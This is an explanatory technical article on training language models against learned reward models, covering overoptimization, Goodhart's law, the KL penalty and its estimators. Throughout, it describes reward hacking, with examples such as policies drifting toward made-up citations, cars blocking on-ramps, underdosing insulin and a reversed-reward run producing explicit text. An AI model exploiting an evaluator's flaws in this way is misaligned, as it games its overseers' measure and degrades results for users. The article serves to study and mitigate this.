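# Optimization strength as distance from the data on which a reward model or evaluator was validated

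## How language models are trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a good summary or a helpful reply. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to these comparisons so that it can score any new answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of a larger set of "post-training" methods, which now also include training on problems whose answers a program can check.

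The scoring model stands in for human judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect. Its developers can compare it with people's choices on only a limited set of answers, and later training changes the language model's answers.

### From comparisons to a score

Most later work starts from the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. For roughly 13,000 prompts, they collected demonstrations of good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

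This supervised stage produces a *policy*, which is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but every possible response has a definite probability. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model at this point, called the *reference policy*, and measure how far later training moves the model from it.

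The next step is to collect comparisons between responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The dataset records the second reply as the preferred one. Comparisons are easier to collect than absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ouyang's team had labelers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In many newer systems, another language model does some or all of the comparing.

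A *reward model* turns these choices into numbers. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that produces probabilities for the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score. To fit the scores to the choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A as

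P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give response A a 50 percent chance of being preferred over response B. A one-point lead raises A's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each recorded choice. This value is about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

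Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and Ouyang's team therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The data also determine a response's score only through comparisons with other responses. For a response unlike any that people compared, the reward model extrapolates a score from patterns it learned from other responses.

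The last stage uses the scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for straying from the reference policy. A simpler option, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

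Training against a learned reward works. In Ouyang et al., labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Proxy reward and true reward

A reward model is one kind of *evaluator*, which is anything whose scores developers optimize. Other evaluators include a language model acting as judge, a suite of software tests, and a proof checker. The evaluator's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers want, and nobody can measure it directly. Human ratings come closest, but they are noisy. Ouyang's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

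Experimenters often use a reward model in place of human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model can easily score any output, they could track both true and proxy reward throughout training. However, the gold model is itself a neural network built in much the same way as the proxies, and human preferences may differ from a reward model in ways that the gold model does not reproduce.

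Gao and colleagues studied *overoptimization*, the stage at which further optimization raises proxy reward while true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward on both training prompts and new ones, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

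### What a held-out accuracy covers

Before using a reward model, developers test it on comparisons it was not trained on. In one such test, Ouyang's team divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by labelers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers in the training groups. Because people often disagree with one another, a model could not score much higher.

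It is also an average over particular responses. Most of the comparisons in that project involved outputs from the supervised models, and some involved outputs from policies already trained with PPO. An evaluator's *validation distribution* consists of the prompts and responses used to train it and measure its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy only with respect to a distribution of output pairs. It also notes that, in ordinary practice, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs during policy training, while benchmarks contain responses from other sources.

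A reward model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare kind of response. Suppose one response in a thousand contains made-up citations, and the reward model gets every comparison involving such a response wrong. This affects about two comparisons in a thousand, so the measured accuracy drops by at most 0.2 percentage points. That drop would go unnoticed, since the margins of error on the two InstructGPT figures were 0.4 and 0.9 points. If the policy then changes until half its responses contain made-up citations, three quarters of the pairs drawn from it include at least one such response, and the same unchanged reward model ranks at most a quarter of all pairs correctly.

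The *validated region* is the set of outputs common enough under the validation distribution for the measured accuracy to be informative about them. A kind of response that appears in a tenth of the test comparisons is clearly inside the region, and one that appears in none of them is outside it, however high the overall accuracy. The region has no sharp boundary, because for kinds of response between these extremes, it depends on how many comparisons the developers collected. Reward models can generalize beyond the region, sometimes well, so their scores there may be correct, but the test gives no assurance that they are.

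An evaluator's accuracy can drop when the outputs it scores change. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often automatic scores agreed with labelers about which of two summaries was better. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one, agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from supervised models. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the researchers' own reward models agreed 62 percent of the time.

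More data from the same policy will not necessarily keep a reward model accurate as training changes that policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even with unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy produced the responses. When a single score per response cannot reproduce people's choices exactly, the fit favors the pairs that occur most often. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted perfectly to the initial policy's outputs is in general no longer the best fit once the policy has changed, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems a safe assumption for now.

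In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's held-out accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and optimized policies against the other nine. Accuracy helped to predict policy quality, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. But reward models with nearly the same accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

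Wen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of testing the reward model on responses from the model that developers plan to optimize. They found no consistent gain, as the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose slightly, to 0.65, for PPO. This is evidence against the simple view that matching the test to the policy solves the problem. The evidence is limited, though, because the responses came from the model before optimization, and the problem is supposed to arise with responses from the optimized model. Another of their results is consistent with that explanation. The most predictive tests for PPO, which pushed responses further up the true-reward ranking, compared high-ranked responses with middling ones, while those for best-of-n, which optimized less strongly, compared middling responses with poor ones.

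### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To say that a policy has moved "far" takes a number, and the usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Take a response y that the new policy produces, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the new policy's responses:

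KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / reference(y) ).

The divergence is measured in *nats* when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero for two identical policies. Developers cannot sum over every possible text, so they sample responses from the new policy, compute the log-probability of each under both policies, and average the differences.

The made-up citations serve again. Sort the responses to a prompt into two kinds, ordinary ones with probability 0.999 under the reference policy and ones with made-up citations with probability 0.001. Training moves the policy to half and half and changes nothing else. Then

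KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.999) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ −0.35 + 3.11 = 2.76 nats.

Nearly all of the KL divergence comes from the once-rare responses with made-up citations, whose probability has grown 500-fold. If the policy made up citations every time, the divergence would be log(1000), or 6.9 nats.

Swapping the two policies, so that the average is taken over the reference policy's responses, changes the KL divergence. The divergence of the reference policy from the half-and-half policy is only 0.69 nats. Its divergence from the policy that always makes up citations is infinite, because that policy gives zero probability to the ordinary responses that the reference policy nearly always produces. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a metric in the mathematical sense. People in the field still call it a distance, which Lambert defends as a convenience. RLHF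 usually uses the direction calculated above, which averages over the new policy's responses and heavily penalizes those that the reference policy would rarely have produced.

The number depends only on probabilities, not on the content of the responses. Whether a move of 2.76 nats is harmless or ruinous depends on which responses became more common and how the evaluator scores them. The reference policy is also distinct from the validation distribution, although the two often start out close.

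In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote of keeping a policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues said they did not know how far they could optimize before their reward model's evaluations became useless, since it had been trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries. They found that light optimization improved the summaries but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. This does not always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small model trained on questions with known answers, with a language model judge supplying the reward, and the researchers compared reward with correctness on all 25,600 responses in each run. The gap between the two stayed flat as the policy changed, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. These results raise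 the question of how far a policy can move before the evaluator's checked accuracy stops being meaningful, and what sets that limit.

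## The argument that stronger optimization leaves the validated region

The usual explanation of overoptimization is that training changes the responses the evaluator has to score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likens this to covariate shift, a familiar problem in statistics in which people fit a model to one population of inputs and apply it to another. In the textbook case, something outside the model changes the inputs. In reinforcement learning the evaluator's own scores steer the change. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

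1. Developers know an evaluator's accuracy only on the validation distribution.
2. Optimization moves the policy's probability toward responses with high scores.
3. Very high scores are rare under the validation distribution.
4. Where scores are very high, the evaluator's errors are larger than elsewhere, or selection has favored the flattering ones.
5. The gap between proxy reward and true reward therefore grows with optimization.

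As Zhao points out, this is not a theorem about every reward model. Each premise has exceptions.

### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 concerns what developers know, so an evaluator could still be right everywhere. A designer who writes a reward by hand, for instance, usually has some reason to think it tracks the goal, but that reason tends to rest on a familiar range of behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Although nobody had collected a validation set, the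 proxy still had a validated region, which was ordinary human driving.

Premise 2 is almost true by definition. If the average score from a fixed evaluator goes up, probability must have moved toward higher-scoring responses. How fast it moves depends on the training. When developers penalize KL divergence from the reference policy, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(score/β), where β is the size of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If one response scores three points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 20 when β is 1 and about 400 when β is 0.5. Real training stops short of the optimal policy and also changes features of the responses that the score ignores. The number of training steps is therefore a poor guide to how far the policy has moved toward higher-scoring responses, but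 the policy still moves in that direction.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. A response can have a rare score without being a rare *kind* of response. The best of a thousand summaries may just be a good summary, with nothing in it that the test data lacked. Top scores are not always rare either. If the reference policy writes programs that pass their tests 40 percent of the time, a policy that always passes and otherwise changes nothing is only log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats away. The premise is strongest when the scale is open-ended, or when some odd behavior scores higher than good work. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the second case in their simulators, where the optimized policies usually ended up in situations with high proxy reward and low true reward that the original policy hardly ever reached.

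Premise 4 makes two claims, and the first is the more doubtful. Extrapolation often goes wrong, but the flat gap in the *Calibrated Decision Rewards* runs suggests that it need not. Errors can also go in either direction. If a reward model underrates unfamiliar responses, training steers away from them, and the only loss is any good responses among them.

The claim about flattering errors needs much weaker assumptions. Even if the evaluator overrates and underrates every kind of response equally often, training makes the overrated ones more common, so the errors that averaged out on the test data no longer do. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for the exponential formula above. A small prediction error under the reference policy does not guarantee a good optimized policy, because the exponential weighting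 can magnify mild errors where reward is high. In the simplified neural reward model the paper analyzes, lowering β increases both the policy's potential gain and the harm from the reward model's errors, so only a certain range of β gives a good policy.

The conclusion, then, describes a tendency, and it leaves open whether true reward falls, since the gap between proxy and true reward can widen while both rise. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings, including RLHF with a larger reward model used as the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with true reward under the original policy, but unrestrained optimization left true reward lower than at the start. Most of the settings they chose already had a record of this failure, so the result shows that it happens in quite varied systems but is weak evidence of how often.

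### A ceiling on the error

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives an upper limit on how large the gap can become. Let P be the distribution of prompts and responses on which developers trained the reward model, and Q the distribution that the new policy produces. Let e be the error on a single response, proxy reward minus true reward. Let w be the ratio Q/P for that response, so that w = 500 if the response is 500 times as likely under Q as under P.

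An average over Q is the same as an average over P in which each response counts w times:

E_Q[e] = E_P[w · e].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its two factors:

|E_P[w · e]| ≤ √E_P[w²] · √E_P[e²].

The *chi-squared divergence* of Q from P is the average of (w − 1)² over P. Multiplied out, it equals E_P[w²] − 2E_P[w] + 1. Because the probabilities in Q add up to one, E_P[w] = 1, and therefore E_P[w²] = 1 + χ²(Q‖P). Putting this into the inequality gives

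|E_Q[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) · √E_P[e²].

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, a property of the evaluator alone. The factor before it measures how much changing the policy can amplify that error. It equals 1 for an unchanged policy and grows quickly once the policy makes responses that were rare in the data more likely. The derivation requires P to assign nonzero probability to everything the new policy produces, and both factors to be finite. Tang and colleagues also split the amplification into a part due to new prompts and a part due to the new policy.

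The made-up citations from the previous section, with their reference probability of 0.001, can now carry a score. Say that the evaluator overscores them by one point and scores everything else correctly. Assume that the validation data came from the reference policy. The root-mean-square error is then √(0.001 × 1²), or about 0.032, which looks excellent. The half-and-half policy, 2.76 nats away, has an average error of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the bound,

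1 + χ² = 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 ≈ 250.25.

The square root is 15.8, and 15.8 × 0.0316 is also 0.5.

The bound is nearly exact in this case because all of the evaluator's error is on the responses the policy moved toward. Suppose instead that the evaluator scores every response wrong by 0.032, some too high and some too low. The root-mean-square error is the same, but now no policy can have an average error above 0.032, while the bound still allows 0.5. Developers who know only the root-mean-square error cannot tell which of these two evaluators they have.

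The same example shows how abruptly the trouble can arrive. If all responses are equally good in truth, those with made-up citations score one point above the rest, and the exponential formula gives their share for each penalty:

| Penalty β | Share of responses with made-up citations | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.145 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 |

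A developer who cut the penalty from 1 to 0.25 would see little change, but cutting it to 0.1 would ruin the policy.

The bound is hard to use in practice because it depends on the root-mean-square error. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, people's comparisons do not normally reveal this error, because computing it requires the true reward. The bound also becomes useless fairly soon as the KL divergence grows. The quantity 1 + χ² is never smaller than e raised to the KL divergence, so the amplification is at least e^(KL/2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 no later than about 4.6 nats, and no error on that scale can be larger than 1 anyway. The bound therefore establishes that the error can grow with distance, but whether it does depends on where the evaluator's errors lie.

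Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a condition under which true reward must improve. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the original policy. True reward improves if the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under that policy, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a gain of 0.44 standard deviations is enough. At the same correlation, the half-and-half citation policy, whose divergence is 249, would need a gain of 6.9 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee by assuming the worst true reward that fits a given correlation with the proxy. In both results, a better proxy allows a larger divergence from the original policy, but only if the developers have some way of knowing r.

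### Selecting noise and extrapolating

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers, and two of them explain most of premise 4.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection of noise. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus an independent random error. A response with a very high score then probably has both a high true reward and a large positive error. If the two are normally distributed with the same spread, error accounts for half of a high score's excess over the average, on average. Responses that score 4 points above average are typically 2 points above it in true reward, and those that score 8 points above are typically 4 above. The gap doubles from 2 points to 4, as the argument implies, but true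 reward doubles too. These responses need not be unusual. The effect occurs wherever the evaluator is inexact, even in the middle of the validated region, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. It is also fairly benign, because someone who knows how large the noise is can discount the scores, and the response with the highest score still has the highest expected true reward.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the relationship between score and goal was observed to hold, so using the score requires extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can fail. First, the fitted relationship may be too simple. Suppose true reward is x − x²/20 for some feature x, and all the data have x between 0 and 2. Within that range, the line "reward = x" is never wrong by more than 0.2. But at x = 10, where true reward peaks at 5, the line predicts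 10, and at x = 20 it predicts 20 when true reward is zero. Second, the relationship itself may change. An instrument can measure wind speed correctly up to the speeds it was built for and read too low above them, and no amount of data from ordinary days would reveal this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the system's behavior changes sharply.

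Gao and colleagues reasoned that noise selection alone could not have made true reward fall in their experiments. If true rewards are normally distributed, and the noise is either normal or confined to a small range, true reward should keep rising with the proxy. It fell instead, which they attributed mainly to extrapolation, though they allowed that the noise might have had a different shape.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, determines whether heavy optimization is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a flaw in the evaluator adds 10 points to the score of one response in 100,000, regardless of quality. If developers keep only responses that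 score above 3, average quality is about 3.3. If they keep only those that score above 7, almost all of the remaining responses are ones that triggered the flaw, and average quality falls to about zero, the same as before any selection. If the flaw favored gibberish, average quality would fall much lower.

One could classify this flaw as noise or as extrapolation. The distinction hardly matters for detecting it, since a test set of a few thousand comparisons would probably contain no instance, but it helps in choosing a remedy. A common precaution is to collect fresh labels from time to time and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that this reduces the loss they attribute to extrapolation but leaves the regressional part unchanged.

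In *causal* Goodhart, the measured quantity has been correlated with the goal, but changing it does not advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. In the standard story, a colonial government in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

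### Distance without damage, and damage without distance

Distance from the reference policy is easy to measure, but it is at best a rough gauge of how far to trust the score.

Suppose a policy begins half its answers with a greeting that the reference policy used once in a thousand. As with the made-up citations, this puts the policy 2.76 nats from the reference. If the greeting affects neither the quality of the answers nor the evaluator's scores, the average error does not change. Three independent changes of this kind add up to 8.3 nats. Gao and colleagues also note that changes unrelated to reward can increase KL divergence, which is one reason they advise against using it to compare different methods of optimization.

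A policy can also move a long way and stay inside the validated region. Suppose developers have thoroughly tested a kind of response that makes up a tenth of the validation data. A policy that produces only this kind is log(10) = 2.3 nats from the reference, nearly as far as the half-and-half citation policy, but the amplification factor in the bound is only √10, or 3.2, compared with 15.8. The two policies have similar KL divergences because the logarithm compresses large probability ratios. Some researchers prefer to penalize chi-squared divergence during training because it does not compress them.

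Even a small move away from the reference policy can do serious harm. Suppose the rare response is code that deletes a user's files, and the evaluator overrates it by 100 points. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the policy 0.014 nats, about a two-hundredth of the distance in the citation example, but raises the average error from 0.1 to 1. The bound still holds, because the error is severe enough to make the root-mean-square error 3.2 even under the reference policy. But developers would have to estimate that figure from a sample, and a sample of 500 responses has a 61 percent chance of containing no such code, in which case they would measure an error of zero.

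Distance can also mislead when a system acts many times in succession. Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes in which the true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that is slightly more likely at each step to give a little less insulin stays close to the original policy in its choice of actions, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that almost no form of penalty on the distance between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their bound instead depends on how much the two policies differ in the situations they bring about. The two measures coincide for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but can differ widely for an agent that uses tools or works over many turns.

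## The KL penalty as a price on leaving the reference policy

Distance from the reference policy is a rough guide to how far to trust a score, but developers can estimate it during training and charge for it. For each prompt, they train the policy π to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ reference),

where r(y) is the proxy reward for response y. The coefficient β acts as a price, because each nat of KL divergence costs β points of reward. At β = 0.1, the half-and-half citation policy, which is 2.76 nats from the reference, has to raise the average score by at least 0.276 points to be worth the move.

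### The best policy at each price

The exponential formula for the optimal policy follows from this objective in a few lines. Define a candidate policy

π*(y) = reference(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of reference(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/reference(y)) + β · log Z.

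Now put this into J. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(y)/reference(y)), so the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical policies, so J is highest when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show that training with the penalty amounts to moving the policy toward a fixed target. The scores, the reference policy and β determine that target before training begins.

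Z drops out when comparing two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = reference(a)/reference(b) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

This ratio explains why made-up citations came to dominate suddenly as β fell. Their odds start at 1 to 999. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies those odds by e^5, or about 148, giving these responses a 13 percent share. Halving β to 0.1 squares the multiplier to about 22,000 and raises their share to the 96 percent found earlier. The policy's distance from the reference rises from 0.5 nats to 6.4. A developer who has seen nothing go wrong at several values of β therefore has little basis for predicting what will happen at the next one.

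The change is more gradual in some settings. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) solves a case in which the reference policy is a mixture of bell curves and reward falls off with distance from a target point. As β decreases, the center of each curve moves steadily toward the target, but below a critical β the model collapses onto the target. This critical value depends largely on the width of the curves.

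### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

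This reading explains why the objective needs the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They accept that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but argue that a full distribution is still useful, for example to show how uncertain the model is.

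The Bayesian reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal policy because they knew the reward function. After training on two million samples, their policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem that is harder to fix, in which the model cannot represent the target exactly. When β is small, the objective then favors whichever available policy gives valid answers most reliably, even if it gives only a few different ones.

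However, the Bayesian reading does not show that the evidence is good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, e raised to the difference between two scores is the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. With β = 1, the update multiplies the responses' relative probability by those odds. With β = 0.1, it raises the odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent judgments of the same strength had agreed. But the scores come from a single reward model, so any error it makes about made-up citations is also counted ten times. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and acknowledge that it is always a proxy. They also say that their framework offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

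Developers also count the same evidence more than once when they reset the reference policy to the current policy and train again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this with KL coefficient β have the same optimum as one round with β/k. In its experiments, the two methods behaved similarly in proxy reward, but resetting gave significantly higher true reward. The shared optimum cannot explain that difference, so the result must also depend on the path training takes.

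### Estimating the divergence during training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Developers average these sums across responses to estimate the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the sum from the reward of each response. The sum can be negative for a single response, because the policy sometimes samples one that is less likely than it was under the reference policy, but the true average, which is the KL divergence, cannot be negative.

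Researchers call this log-ratio the K1 estimator. A common alternative, K3, uses the ratio ρ of a token's reference probability to its current probability and computes ρ − 1 − log ρ. If training has doubled a token's probability, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If training has halved it, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. Both have the correct average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) instead reduces the noise by computing the divergence over all possible next tokens at each step, not only the one sampled.

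*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL estimator with the correct average can still push training in the wrong direction. Changing the model's parameters alters both the estimate for a given response and how often the policy generates that response. The correct gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the parameters, includes both effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in how often responses occur, while adding it to the loss that training minimizes captures only the change in the estimate.

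For K1, the change in the estimate averages out to zero. Subtracting K1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss contributes noise and, on average, no pull toward the reference policy. K3 gives a biased gradient in either place. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems using all four combinations:

| Estimator and placement | Gradient for whole-response KL | Training |
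|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Biased | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, popularized K3 in the loss. It probably stays stable because it in effect penalizes the opposite direction of KL divergence, token by token. K1 in the reward still gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside the training domain for one model, and 16 percent and 4 percent for the other. The reward in these runs came from checking answers against known solutions, so the results concern stability and accuracy and do not test protection against a faulty evaluator. They also show that two teams reporting the same β may be applying quite different penalties.

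Many implementations also clip the log-ratio so that a few extreme samples do not dominate. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data does not remove. The error is largest for the responses whose probability has risen most. With a limit of 5 nats on the whole-response log-ratio, a response that has become 10,000 times as likely is penalized no more than one that has become about 150 times as likely.

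A fixed β does not guarantee a particular distance from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. At each step, the controller raised β by up to 2 percent if the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2 percent if it was below. The target was 6 nats for training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

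Setting a target for the KL divergence avoids some of the abruptness of setting β directly. At the optimum in the citation example, a target of 1 nat allows made-up citations in 22 percent of responses, and a target of 2 nats allows 39 percent. The corresponding values of β are 0.177 and 0.155, close enough that a developer setting β by hand could easily miss the difference. But a target doesn't steer the policy's movement toward good responses, and choosing one takes experience. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes using a controller and discarding any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because in the researchers' experience larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. According to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, most developers have since returned to a small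 fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

### What the penalty is for

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took a network that had learned to write melodies from data and trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. It did the same for molecules, with rewards for drug-like properties. A frozen copy of the original network served as the reference. The paper did not rely fully on either the rewards or the data, because hand-written rewards are often incomplete and training on data alone produced wandering tunes.

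*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations. The chatbots could not test new replies on people, so overestimates of the reward for unfamiliar replies would have gone uncorrected. The researchers split the penalty into two parts. One rewards replies that are likely under the reference policy, which keeps the model close to what the data covers, and the other rewards variety. Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when fine-tuning GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarization in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT in 2022.

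The penalty has acquired several purposes over this history, and it serves some much better than others. It is good at keeping text fluent. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, labelers judged only whether a text was positive or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment produced nonsensical strings of cheerful words.

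A model can write fluently even when it is being trained toward the wrong goal, though. In one of their runs, a bug reversed the reward while training still pulled the model toward natural text. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training finished.

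The penalty does less to preserve variety. A policy that stops giving half of the reference's answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of only log(2) = 0.69 nats, which is a penalty of 0.07 points at β = 0.1. *ARMOR* (2026) reports both directions of KL divergence during training. Raising β sharply reduced the direction used in the penalty, but the reverse direction, which grows when a policy drops answers that the reference gives, fell much more slowly.

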